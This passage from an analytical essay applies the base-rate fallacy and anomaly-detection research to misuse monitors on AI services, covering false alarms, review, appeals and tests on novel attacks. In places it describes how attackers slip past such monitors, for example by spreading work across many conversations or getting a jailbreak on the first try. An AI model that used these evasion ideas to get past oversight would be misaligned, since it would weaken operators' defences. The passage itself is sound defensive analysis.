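Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) applied this reasoning to computer security, and the 2000 paper developed it. The argument makes four assumptions about a small installation with a couple of dozen users:

- Its computers write 1,000,000 log records a day.
- Intruders attack it twice a day.
- Each intrusion touches ten records, an estimate from an earlier study of the traces intruders leave.
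- One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms and can't cope if more than about half of them are false.

The first three assumptions fix the base rate. Twenty records in a million are hostile, or 0.00002.

Let I stand for an intrusion, ¬I for harmless activity and A for an alarm. P(I|A), the probability of an intrusion given an alarm, is the precision. There are two ways to calculate the probability that a record is both hostile and flagged, and they must agree:

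P(A) × P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I)

Dividing both sides by P(A) gives Bayes' theorem. Every alarm comes from either an intrusion or harmless activity, so P(A) is the sum of those two possibilities:

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(¬I) × P(A|¬I)]

Here P(A|I) is the detection rate and P(A|¬I) is the false-positive rate. Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only one harmless case in 100,000:

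0.00002 × 1 ÷ (0.00002 × 1 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.67

About two-thirds of alarms are then real. Axelsson gives 66 per cent (the 1999 version prints "0.66%", evidently a slip). If the detector catches 70 per cent of intrusions instead of all of them, precision falls to 58 per cent. If it catches every intrusion but has a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2 per cent.

Axelsson groups a day's records into 100,000 events of ten records each, and two of those events are intrusions. A false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 produces one false alarm a day alongside the two real ones, while a rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms.

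When attacks are rare, about half of the alarms are real if the false-positive rate equals the base rate times the detection rate. An operator should therefore compare the false-positive rate with the proportion of records that are attacks it expects to catch. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, since a detector that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.998 per cent of Axelsson's records correctly.

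Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results from the time. Every anomaly detector in the comparison had a false-positive rate at least ten times too high, while a few other systems came close to meeting the requirement. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still has no clear idea what counts as a low false-positive rate.

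The formula is a theorem, so a critic has to challenge the assumptions. Axelsson calls the probabilities subjective and says that future work should measure them. The limit on the false alarms a security officer can tolerate came from research on settings such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had yet done similar studies on intrusion detection.

### A million windows a day

The window test by Liu and colleagues wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of harmless windows. At that rate, a service that receives 1.5 billion queries a day and divides them into a million windows of 1,500 would have about 3,000 false alarms a day. If staff needed ten minutes to check each one, the work would occupy more than 60 people working eight-hour days.

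The next table varies the base rate and keeps the detection rate at 93.7 per cent, the test's rate for windows in which a tenth of the queries are hostile. The last column shows the false-positive rate at which half the alarms would be real.

| Share of windows with an attack | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision | False-positive rate needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10 | 93,700 | 2,700 | 97% | 10.4% |
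| 1 in 100 | 9,370 | 2,970 | 76% | 0.95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 937 | 2,997 | 24% | 0.094% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94 | 3,000 | 3% | 0.0094% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 3,000 | 0.3% | 0.00094% |

The detector is the same in every row. It would be excellent at a service under constant attack, but almost all of its alarms would be false at a service where attacks are rare. An operator that doesn't know its base rate of attacks can't tell which row applies until it has investigated many alarms.

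The shared-memory monitor that Brown and colleagues tested refused something in 1.47 per cent of harmless conversations, or 14,700 in every million. Its precision is harder to calculate because its detection rate of 65.8 per cent is measured per campaign, while its false-positive rate is measured per conversation. A table like the one above would also need the number of hostile conversations the monitor refused.

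Benchmarks can hide the problem because they contain so many attacks. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) test monitors on records of AI agents at work. One part of the benchmark contains 582 harmful records and 583 harmless ones, and monitors may flag up to 10 per cent of harmless cases. A monitor that caught every attack and flagged 10 per cent of harmless cases would have a precision of 91 per cent on these records. On a service where one case in 10,000 is an attack, its precision would be 0.1 per cent. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare in practice. They avoid F1, a popular score that combines precision with the detection rate, because it changes with the share of harmful cases in the test.

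### What 2,100 windows can establish

The lower rows of the table call for false-positive rates that a test of this size can't confirm. If the true rate is *p* and the windows are independent, the probability that *n* harmless windows produce no false alarms is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true false-alarm rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* harmless windows falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. So even if all 2,100 harmless windows in Liu and colleagues' main experiment had passed, they could have concluded with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate was below about 0.14 per cent, or 1 in 700. To show that it was below 1 in 100,000, they would have needed about 300,000 harmless windows, or 450 million queries, without a false alarm.

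About six windows failed, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. At the imaginary service, that would mean between 1,000 and 6,200 false alarms a day. A separate run with one random seed and a clean baseline gave a rate of 1.1 per cent, which would mean 11,000 false alarms a day.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because windows drawn from the same test queries aren't independent. If a dataset had 5,000 harmless test queries, 50 windows of 1,500 would use each query 15 times on average. Drawing a million more windows would give a very precise false-positive rate for those 5,000 queries, but it wouldn't show the rate for queries from next month's customers.

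Setting the threshold is just as difficult. This experiment made 1,000 comparisons between harmless batches, so the highest score roughly indicates what to expect once in 1,000 comparisons, but the data contain almost no information about scores that occur once in 100,000. An operator that wanted a false alarm rate that low would have to collect far more harmless traffic or guess the shape of the distribution beyond the highest observed scores.

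Sample size matters less for Brown and colleagues' figure, which is based on about 400 refusals.

### Judging accounts instead of requests

Axelsson acknowledges that the choice of unit affects the argument. Someone using a stolen identity may leave many more than ten records, which gives a detector more evidence. An AI service could likewise judge accounts instead of requests, which would usually raise the base rate.

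Suppose a service has a million accounts that each send 100 requests a day. Attackers control 100 of these accounts, and each of those sends ten hostile requests a day. One request in 100,000 is hostile, but one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, so the base rate is ten times higher for accounts. The monitor catches half of hostile requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. The table compares three rules, ignoring false alarms on the attackers' own harmless requests.

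| What raises an alarm | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any flagged request | 500 | 100,000 | 0.5% |
| An account with at least one flagged request | 100 | 95,200 | 0.1% |
| An account with at least three flagged requests | 95 | 150 | 39% |

Counting flagged accounts instead of flagged requests lowers precision by itself, because each attacker's several alarms merge into one, while the false alarms fall mostly on different accounts and barely merge. Requiring three flagged requests from an account in one day raises precision greatly, because the detector should very rarely make three mistakes about the same honest customer in a day.

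That reasoning depends on the monitor's mistakes being independent, and for some customers they won't be. Say 1,000 of the accounts belong to security professionals, and the monitor flags 5 per cent of their requests because they often ask about malware. The overall false-positive rate per request rises only from 0.1 to 0.105 per cent. But about 880 of the professionals will have at least three flagged requests. They account for most of the false alarms, and precision falls from 39 to about 8 per cent.

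Evidence from ordinary corporate networks suggests that pooling related alerts helps. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested the practice of giving an alert more weight when other alerts concern the same user or machine. Their system takes into account the number, variety and rarity of these alerts, whether they recur on a regular schedule, and the severity of the underlying rule. Across eight collections of alerts, it ranked real alerts above false ones with an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone.

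The variety of rules triggered may be the most useful of these clues for the security professionals. A harmless program with an odd setting tends to trigger the same rule repeatedly, while an attack with several stages is more likely to trigger different ones. A monitor could treat forty malware questions as one clue and look for another kind, such as a new network address.

Uetz and colleagues rank individual alerts rather than scoring users. They argue that an analyst who learned only that a user was risky would still have to read that user's alerts to find out why. Four of their five environments were test networks. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a score of 0.92 is compatible with very low precision on a service where attacks are rare. A score that high still means that a team with time for only 50 alerts should find more attacks by starting at the top of the list.

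### Second checks and shared mistakes

An operator can also send every alarm to a second detector. If the two make independent mistakes, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two mediocre detectors can be much more precise together than either is alone. With the same million accounts and 100 attackers, a first check that catches 90 per cent of attackers and flags 1 per cent of honest customers raises 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, a precision of 0.9 per cent. A second check with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged accounts, would leave 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones, a precision of 45 per cent.

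However, only customers flagged by the first check reach the second, so they are not typical. If both checks react to words such as "exploit" and "payload", both will probably flag a teacher of computer security. The table holds the number of real alarms at 81 and varies the share of the first check's false alarms that the second repeats.

| Share of false alarms repeated | False alarms left | Precision |
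|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 45% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 0.8% |

At 50 per cent, the second check's likelihood ratio is only 1.8, although it would still be 90 on a random sample of customers. In the last row, its only effect is to lose nine attackers. An operator that tests the two checks separately and multiplies the results would miss this, so it has to measure the second check on the first one's false alarms.

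The shared-memory monitor probably has some of this problem, because the same model gives the first suspicion score and later reviews the evidence. The review can correct some mistakes, but if the model misjudges a request once, it may well do so again. The published 1.47 per cent covers the whole system, so it already includes any mistakes common to both steps.

Checks that use different evidence should be more independent. If a content classifier flags the accounting firm's prompts, the operator could check whether requests made with the firm's key come from the usual server, or phone the firm. Phoning may be the best check, but no operator can make 10,000 calls a day.

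### Cheaper responses

A low precision matters less if the operator's response does little harm. Let *B* be the benefit of responding to a real attack and *C* the cost of responding to a harmless customer. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile on average when its precision *p* satisfies:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose that banning an attacker saves $10,000 and wrongly banning a customer costs $5,000. Bans are then worthwhile only if precision is above 33 per cent. If a short delay prevents $100 of damage and costs an innocent customer $1 of inconvenience, a precision of 1 per cent is enough. The 3 per cent precision in the table of windows would therefore justify the delay but not the ban.

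This is a good answer to Axelsson for some uses. If the 14,700 wrongly refused conversations were each delayed five seconds instead, customers would lose about 20 hours in total, and most of them might not notice. A log entry disrupts customers even less and could help if someone later investigates the account for another reason. But a log entry doesn't stop an attack by itself, and a five-second delay won't deter a patient thief.

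The operator can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats how long to wait as an optimisation problem. The paper derives the best waiting time and a rule that is simpler to apply. In the paper's simulations, the simpler rule did better than several common policies, including acting after a fixed number of alarms.

Waiting works best when damage builds up slowly, as it may when someone is collecting answers to train a model. In the million-dollar theft, charges mounted at about $2,000 a minute, so waiting an hour would have cost about $120,000. A temporary spending cap would be a sensible compromise there, since it limits the loss while someone contacts the owner.

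### The people who handle alarms

Companies usually send alarms to a security operations centre, a team that watches for attacks and decides which alarms to pursue. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99 per cent in the title is one interviewee's estimate.

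In the interviews, analysts also used "false positive" both for a tool's mistakes and for benign triggers, in which the tool correctly finds what its rule describes but the cause is innocent. One analyst had a customer that sold an item of furniture called a drop table. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the supposed 99 per cent were benign triggers.

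For AI services, the two problems have different remedies. If a monitor flags a cooking recipe as instructions for a chemical weapon, its developers can improve the model. If it correctly identifies a security company's question as being about malware, a better model may not help without information about who the customer is. Analysts often lack such information even about their own company. One team puzzled over a surge of unusual network traffic until it learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone.

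*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from a centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 per cent of them, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, corresponded to true attacks, while 49 per cent were benign triggers. Axelsson's guess of two intrusions a day was not far off for this centre, but the share of its alerts that were real was about one two-hundredth of the 2 per cent at which Axelsson expected people to stop caring about alerts.

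Analysts respond to false alarms by adding exceptions to their rules. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to Sigma, a large public collection of detection rules, using a program that recognises when a change makes a rule ignore something. Contributors added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. The researchers estimate that about 87 per cent of exceptions were still in force after three years. Each exception may have been sensible when it was added, but together they leave more and more activity that the rules can't detect, so false alarms can reduce the detection rate long after analysts have forgotten them.

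There is less evidence that false alarms make people worse at judging the alarms they do read. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, recruited 52 volunteers at a university, mostly through computing mailing lists and courses, and analysed the results of 51. The volunteers looked at simulated alarms about people logging in from two distant cities within a short time. One group saw 25 real alarms and 25 false ones, while the other saw 7 real and 43 false (86 per cent false).

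| Median result | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of real alarms passed on | 83% | 86% |
| Share of passed-on alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time taken | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in the first row was not statistically significant, but the other two were. Layman and Roden interpret the fall from 80 to 33 per cent as a loss of analyst precision. The base rate probably explains most of this fall too. An analyst who escalates 80 per cent of real alarms and 20 per cent of false ones would have a precision of 80 per cent in the first group and 39 per cent in the second, without judging any alarm differently. The average share of correct decisions was almost identical in the two groups, at 75 and 76 per cent. The extra time is better evidence that false alarms affect analysts, since both groups judged the same number of alarms.

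The experiment counts against Axelsson's assumption that people lose faith in a detector once half of its alarms are false. But it lasted only about an hour, and its false alarm rate of 86 per cent was mild compared with the centre where only one alert in 10,000 was an attack. Layman and Roden mention an earlier study of fraudulent emails in which detection dropped only when 99 per cent of messages were harmless. *Characterizing Human Performance*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, likewise reports that analysts develop a "no threat" bias when false alarms are very common. It adds that researchers have seen this in laboratories but have seldom studied it in real workplaces.

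Ignoring even one alarm can be expensive. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that when thieves broke into the American retailer Target in 2013, its new detection software found their malware. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

### Customers flagged by mistake

Human review is a common safeguard against wrongful bans, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for their detector, along with a clear way to appeal. How much it helps depends on how good the reviewers are. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre six cases drawn from its own alarms, and the analysts decided correctly 83 per cent of the time.

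Suppose human reviewers at an AI service did equally well on real and false alarms, and each alarm concerned one account. In the table of windows, the row with one attack in 10,000 has 94 real alarms and 3,000 false ones. The reviewers would confirm about 78 of the real alarms and 510 of the false ones. If the operator banned every confirmed account, 87 per cent of the banned customers would be innocent. Review would cut the number of wrongful bans by more than four-fifths, but most bans would still be wrongful because attacks are so rare.

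The mistakes would fall most often on security researchers, malware analysts and students who practise on hacking exercises, because their prompts closely resemble an attacker's. Brown and colleagues' test policy treated such exercises as forbidden, so a monitor that refused one of these students would have been following its instructions correctly. A student might miss a deadline as a result, while a company whose product depends on the model could be banned and find that the product stops working for all its customers.

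An appeal lets a customer supply evidence the reviewer lacked. A security firm, for example, can show its contract with the company whose systems it is testing, which would settle many benign triggers quickly. But the customer needs to know what the operator objected to, and reviewers may struggle to explain this correctly, even when their decision is right. In Moosmann and colleagues' study, only 39 per cent of the analysts' explanations matched the real cause of the alarm, and neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would get it right.

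Successful appeals are also an unreliable measure of how many mistakes an operator makes, because some wrongly banned customers might move to a competitor instead of appealing. If a fifth of the 510 innocent customers appealed and all of them won, the operator would reverse 102 of its 588 bans, or 17 per cent, even though 87 per cent were wrongful. The operator could get a better estimate by thoroughly investigating a random sample of bans, whether or not the customers had complained.

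## Can anomaly detection catch novel attacks?

Operators put up with false alarms partly because anomaly detection might catch attacks that nobody has described yet. How much it helps depends on what is new about the attack.

### Three meanings of "novel"

The mildest case is a new variant of a known attack, where some details change but the method doesn't. A thief with the accounting firm's key might use an unfamiliar client program but still list the models and call one, as thieves usually do. Elastic's rule would still match, because it doesn't check the client program.

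An attacker can also pursue a known goal with a new method. To copy a model in an extraction attack, some attackers build their questions from a fixed template, while others use questions from real chats. A rule written for the template would not match the questions from chats.

Sometimes an attack is novel because its aim is new. When Sysdig described LLMjacking in 2024, attackers had long been stealing cloud keys, but stealing them to resell the victim's access to language models was fairly new. A monitor with a baseline of the stolen key's normal use could still have raised an alarm, because the calls would probably have come from an unfamiliar network.

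Anomaly detectors measure only how far traffic is from normal, regardless of whether the people who write signatures know about the attack. They can therefore flag an attack with a new aim if its traffic is unusual enough, but miss one that uses a new method if its traffic is close to normal.

Strictly, a zero-day attack exploits a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed, but researchers often use the term for any attack missing from a detector's training data. Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026), in *Zero Day Attacks*, reviewed 42 incidents they had collected and two public lists of 380 and 892 entries. They conclude that the flaws were new but the attackers' behaviour was not. This is partly because both public lists include only attacks that exploit unknown or unfixed flaws.

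The distinction is still useful. If a thief gets the accounting firm's key through an unknown flaw in its website, Elastic's rule works as well as it would for any other stolen key. A detector that flags strange behaviour may also miss a zero-day attack whose behaviour is familiar. Jibunoh and colleagues argue that much machine learning research overstates its success by treating zero-day attacks and strange behaviour as the same thing.

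### The argument in four premises

Denning reasoned in 1987 that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves abnormal use, so abnormal use could reveal the exploit. For an AI service, the argument needs four premises:

1. Attacks differ from normal use.
2. The difference shows in what the operator records.
3. Normal use is stable enough to learn.
4. The false alarms are bearable.

If all four are true, the detector needs no description of the attack and should catch new attacks as well as old ones. Two papers on computer networks dispute most of this. *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (Gates and Taylor, 2006) lists nine assumptions behind the research of the time and questions each one. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) asks why researchers had written so much about anomaly detection while network operators used so little of it.

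**Attacks differ from normal use.** This is usually true of a stolen key, because the thief and the owner have different habits. The extraction attack that took its questions from real chats barely differed from normal use, and the window test could not reliably tell it from harmless traffic.

Gates and Taylor add that the reverse assumption, that anomalies are usually attacks, is even weaker. They cite a 2005 study that sorted network anomalies into eight classes, only four of which were potentially malicious. In an older study of a computer science department's network, every anomaly was benign, including one that was a graduate student's project.

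They also deny that attacks are rare. On one day at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 138 outside machines scanning the network made about 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of successful incoming connections. A detector that learned from this traffic would treat scanning as normal. AI services are partly protected because outsiders without a valid key fail authentication and never reach the model. That doesn't help with extraction, where the attacker may be a paying customer.

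Sommer and Paxson's best-known objection is that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its examples than at finding things unlike any of them. A spam filter learns from plenty of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has examples only of normal use and must treat everything else as suspect. This is the "closed world" assumption that gives "Outside the Closed World" its title, and it works only if the examples cover nearly everything that honest users do.

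The accounting firm's invoice program comes close to meeting this condition because it sends one kind of request. A general chatbot doesn't, since some of its users will always make unusual requests. Sommer and Paxson recommend giving a detector a narrow task, so their objection applies much less to a baseline for one program than to a baseline for a whole service.

**Anomaly detection can catch a novel attack only if the attack looks unusual in the records the monitor sees.** Suppose an employee of the accounting firm uses the firm's key to write phishing emails, from the usual server and at about the usual length. The prompts are nothing like invoices, but a monitor that sees only metadata cannot detect the change. A better statistical method would not help, because the metadata does not contain the necessary information.

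Anomaly detection assumes that normal use is stable enough to learn, but AI traffic changes, as Khilar's false alarms in later weeks showed. Gates and Taylor complain that researchers seldom explain how to retrain a detector as traffic changes. Regular updates can also let an attacker's traffic into the baseline.

Gates and Taylor found published research that treated high false-positive rates as acceptable. One study reported a detection rate of 99.9 per cent and a false-positive rate of 14 per cent at the same threshold, but it was unclear whether the percentages referred to packets, sessions or something else. They also note that organisations disagree about what is malicious. A military network may forbid file-sharing programs that are normal at a university. Similarly, one AI service may refuse hacking exercises that another offers to students.

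Sommer and Paxson argue that errors do more harm in intrusion detection than in most uses of machine learning. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time, while a bad product recommendation does a shop almost no harm. This is a good objection to sending every anomaly to a person, but a weaker one if the response is a five-second delay.

They also describe a "semantic gap" between knowing that something is unusual and knowing what it means. GuardDuty narrows this gap by identifying the unfamiliar network, command or model in its alerts, but the analyst must still find out whether the cause is a thief or a user's new laptop. Gates and Taylor doubt that overworked administrators have time for such investigations when they already have plenty of known threats to deal with.

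The premises can be partly true, so it helps to turn them into a calculation. For a collection of new attacks:

detection rate = share that differ from normal × share of those that leave a record × share of those that score above the threshold

If the three shares are 80, 70 and 60 per cent, the detector catches about 34 per cent of attacks, even though each step works more often than not. Unstable traffic and a low limit on false alarms both reduce the last share, because they force the operator to raise the threshold.

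Gates and Taylor propose that an operator first decide which malicious activities matter, then work out which of their traits should look unusual, and monitor those traits. GuardDuty's alert for unusual token volume resembles this approach. The approach should catch new variants and some new methods, but it gives up much of the chance of catching attacks with an aim that nobody has thought of.

### Old and new attacks in the DARPA evaluations

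DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, sponsored two large early tests. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a simulated Air Force base, used software to imitate the traffic of hundreds of programmers, secretaries and managers, and launched attacks amid that traffic.

Lippmann, Fried and colleagues report the results for 1998 in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*. Six research groups received seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labelled, then two weeks of unlabelled traffic that included some types of attack that had not appeared before. The comparison allowed ten false alarms a day, or about one for every 6,600 normal sessions.

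The leading systems caught 63 to 93 per cent of old attacks, depending on the category. They detected new scans and new attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine about as well as old ones. But for new break-ins from outside and new attempts to disrupt a service, they caught fewer than 25 per cent of either.

Much of this difference comes from how new the attacks were. The new scans were closer to variants of the old ones, since they used the same network services and left similar traces. The new break-ins used different services and methods.

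Some of the missed attacks were obvious. In one, the attacker sent about 10,000 identical emails to one user within seconds, and almost every system missed it. Even a crude baseline for mail volume should have caught that. Most of the systems relied on handwritten rules or on patterns learned from earlier attacks, so their failures are mainly evidence against those methods and, if anything, support anomaly detection.

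One system in the 1998 comparison, an anomaly detector, learned the normal sequence of events in certain system programs and flagged departures from it, without using examples of attacks. It caught all 22 attempts to gain full control of one computer, with slightly more than ten false alarms a day. Two systems with handwritten rules caught 77 and 91 per cent of the same attacks, with fewer than one false alarm a day.

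This result is encouraging, but the conditions suited the detector. System programs do much the same thing every day, and the computer kept a detailed log of what they did. An invoice program might offer similar conditions, but people chatting with a model would not.

The 1999 evaluation concentrated on new attacks. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes a test of 18 systems from eight groups against 58 types of attack. With at most ten false alarms a day, the best system in each category caught on average 72 per cent of old attacks not designed for stealth and 19 per cent of new attacks. All the systems completely missed the same ten types.

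Lippmann and colleagues found that systems missed many attacks because of the records they used. Some systems did not monitor the service that the attack used, and others read only the outer details of messages when the evidence was in the content. They conclude that a system will miss an attack if its data contain no trace of it, or if the system doesn't extract the features that would reveal the trace. This applies to anomaly detectors as much as to rules, and the phishing employee's case is another example.

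McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) is a long critique of the evaluations, mainly the first. McHugh noted that Lincoln Laboratory had not shown that its simulated traffic would cause false alarms at the same rate as real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of malformed but innocent data, and the published descriptions of the simulation did not mention any.

The traffic was also light, averaging between 9 and 51 kilobits a second on four days that McHugh examined, compared with about 500 for a university building with about 100 workstations. The attacks were spread fairly evenly across categories, although scans were by far the most common attacks on real networks. The training weeks contained attacks, which made them a doubtful record of normal behaviour for an anomaly detector.

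These criticisms seriously weaken the false-alarm figures, which are not a reliable guide to real networks. They weaken the comparison between old and new attacks less, because both were hidden in the same traffic. Lippmann and colleagues make a similar point about the missed attacks, many of which they could explain from the traces the attacks left and how each system worked.

### Holding out a family of attacks

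Researchers can now make this comparison more cleanly by removing an entire family of attacks from a detector's training data and then testing the detector on that family. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, did this with a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of network traffic. Each record summarises one connection by features such as its duration and packet sizes.

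The study used six families of attack, including port scans, password guessing and attacks on websites. For each family, Zaro trained four detectors on harmless traffic and the other five families, then measured how much of the family left out they caught. Zaro set the threshold using only harmless traffic, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones, and added the missing families only to check that the substitute was realistic. The detection rates below show that it wasn't.

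| Detector | Known attacks | Altered known attacks | Unseen families | Unseen families, later traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% | 69.6% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| 1D-CNN | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% | 18.2% |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | about 95% | 22.8% | not run |

The first two detectors combine many decision trees, and the other two are neural networks. All four would look nearly perfect in a test on known attacks and very good in a test on new variants. The large gap between them appears only in a test on attack families missing from the training data, where one detector catches three-quarters of the attacks and another catches less than a quarter.

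The figures for known attacks overstate performance because Zaro split most of the data at random, so nearly identical connections from the same attack could end up in both training and testing. For the last column, Zaro trained the detectors on the earliest 70 per cent of each family's traffic and tested them on the latest 30 per cent. Detection fell a little further, and the false-positive rate rose from the intended 1 per cent to between 1.4 and 1.6 per cent.

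The figures for unseen families could be too high or too low. Two of the six families are denial-of-service attacks, one from a single source and the other from many, so a detector tested on one had usually trained on the other. This makes the test easier than detecting a truly new method. Each family also counts equally in the average, and the attacks on websites supplied only 32 test records per run, so a handful of records can change the result. But Zaro found a large gap between altered and unseen attacks on a second dataset as well. Results were somewhat better in an earlier study that Zaro cites, where detectors caught most unseen classes but failed on groups whose features differed markedly from those of the training attacks.

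All four detectors in the table learned from labelled attacks, so they are closer to signature detection than to anomaly detection. Sommer and Paxson's point about similarity could explain their failures, since a new attack family may resemble neither the harmless traffic nor the old attacks. Zaro also tested two detectors trained only on harmless traffic. They did not close the gap, although an anomaly detector ought to have the advantage against such attacks.

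Even the best figure in the table might not be enough on a busy service. If one case in 1,000 belongs to a new family, a detector that catches 76.2 per cent of them and flags 1 per cent of harmless cases has a precision of about 7 per cent. At the same false-positive rate, the detector that catches 22.8 per cent has a precision of about 2 per cent.

Brown and colleagues measured a comparable drop on an AI service when attackers pursued a known aim by a new method, spreading the same kind of work across many conversations. At modest false-positive rates, their ordinary monitor caught essentially every attack on the security exercises that stayed within a single conversation, but only about 20 per cent of attacks spread across many.

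The monitor was a general language model with safety instructions and had not been trained specifically on either type of attack, so this isn't a held-out test like Zaro's. The size of the drop also depends on the exercises and thresholds, since the ordinary monitor did much better in the simulated traffic described earlier.

### What makes a test fair

A convincing test of anomaly detection on novel attacks should meet four conditions.

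The detector should learn without attack labels. If it trains on labeled attacks, it may catch new ones only because they resemble the old ones. That result is useful, but it is little evidence that the detector can recognize attacks by how much they differ from normal traffic.

If a detector trains on attacks, testers should keep whole attack families out of the training data and test on those. Holding back a random tenth of the records isn't enough, because the other nine-tenths will contain near-copies of them.

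The test traffic should come from a later date than the training traffic. An operator can't train a detector on future requests, but a random split puts requests from the test period into the training set.

Researchers should set the false-positive rate before they look at the attacks, because a detector can reach almost any detection rate if they choose its threshold afterwards.

Several of these conditions guard against errors listed in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2022). One is data snooping, in which developers use information that the system would not have in practice, for example by tuning a threshold on the test attacks or training on traffic recorded after the test traffic. The paper also lists the base-rate fallacy, comparisons with unsuitable baselines, and testing only in the laboratory.

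The next table applies the four conditions to tests already described.

| Test | No attack examples in training | New types of attack | Later traffic | False-positive rate fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA 1999 | No, for most systems | Yes | Yes, but simulated | No |
| Zaro's four classifiers | No | Yes | For three of them | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues' window test | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
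| Khilar's rerun of the window test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but traffic drifted |

The DARPA entry in the last column is "No" because each system received credit for its best detection rate at up to ten false alarms a day on the test data. A real operator would have to choose the threshold in advance.

Khilar's test meets the most conditions and has the worst results, with many missed campaigns and far more false alarms than intended. This is a reason to discount high figures from random splits, although one comparison can't prove that stricter tests always give worse results.

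A test can also define a new attack badly. *A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System* (2026) reports an accuracy of 99.28 per cent in training and 99.07 per cent on novel attacks, but its evaluation labels a record "zero-day" if the record's distance passes a threshold. The accuracy on novel attacks therefore measures how well the system agrees with a rule about distance, not whether the distant records are attacks or the closer ones are harmless, so it isn't good evidence against Zaro's results. Under this rule, even the Icelandic poem could count as a zero-day attack, and flagging it would raise a detector's score.

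### Novelty in two tests on AI traffic

The window test by Liu and colleagues does well on the first condition because they set its threshold using only harmless traffic, so every attack in the test was new to the detector.

However, the researchers already knew the attacks, which they chose from published work. The 14 pairs of data come from just four families of extraction attack. The detector's perfect score on entirely hostile windows is good evidence about those four families, but four is a small sample for predicting how it would perform against a new family.

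Suppose the four were a random sample of all the extraction methods that an operator will ever face. A detector that works on only 47 per cent of methods would still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all four:

0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47 ≈ 0.05

So a detector could score perfectly on four families and still miss about half of future methods. The thousands of windows in the experiment don't change this, because they only make the results for those four families more precise. The families also aren't a random sample, because researchers can choose only from methods already invented and published.

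The average also depends on which families were included, because some were harder than others. More templates would have raised it, and more questions from real chats would probably have lowered it. An operator also has to choose the window size before knowing how diluted the next campaign will be.

Brown and colleagues were trying to defeat their shared-memory monitor when they found, to their surprise, that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks. They attribute this to attackers reusing variants of the same jailbreak across accounts.

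A monitor can therefore flag a new jailbreak after several variants of it arrive. Under the invented cluster rule from earlier, if each variant scores 0.5, the fifth triggers a review. An attacker who sends 100 variants would face a review for most of them, but one who sends three would not trigger one.

The monitor in effect builds up a description of the attack while people are using it. This is much faster than waiting for a security company to publish a rule, and it may be good enough against anyone who relies on repeating the same attack, such as a seller whose customers all use the same jailbreak. But it still depends on the ordinary monitor rating each attempt as at least slightly suspicious.

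The finding also depends on attackers repeating similar attempts. The testers had a reason to keep adjusting an approach that nearly worked, as many real attackers do. But if an attacker needs only one harmful answer and gets it on the first attempt, there is no repetition for the monitor to detect.

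## What AI companies report having caught

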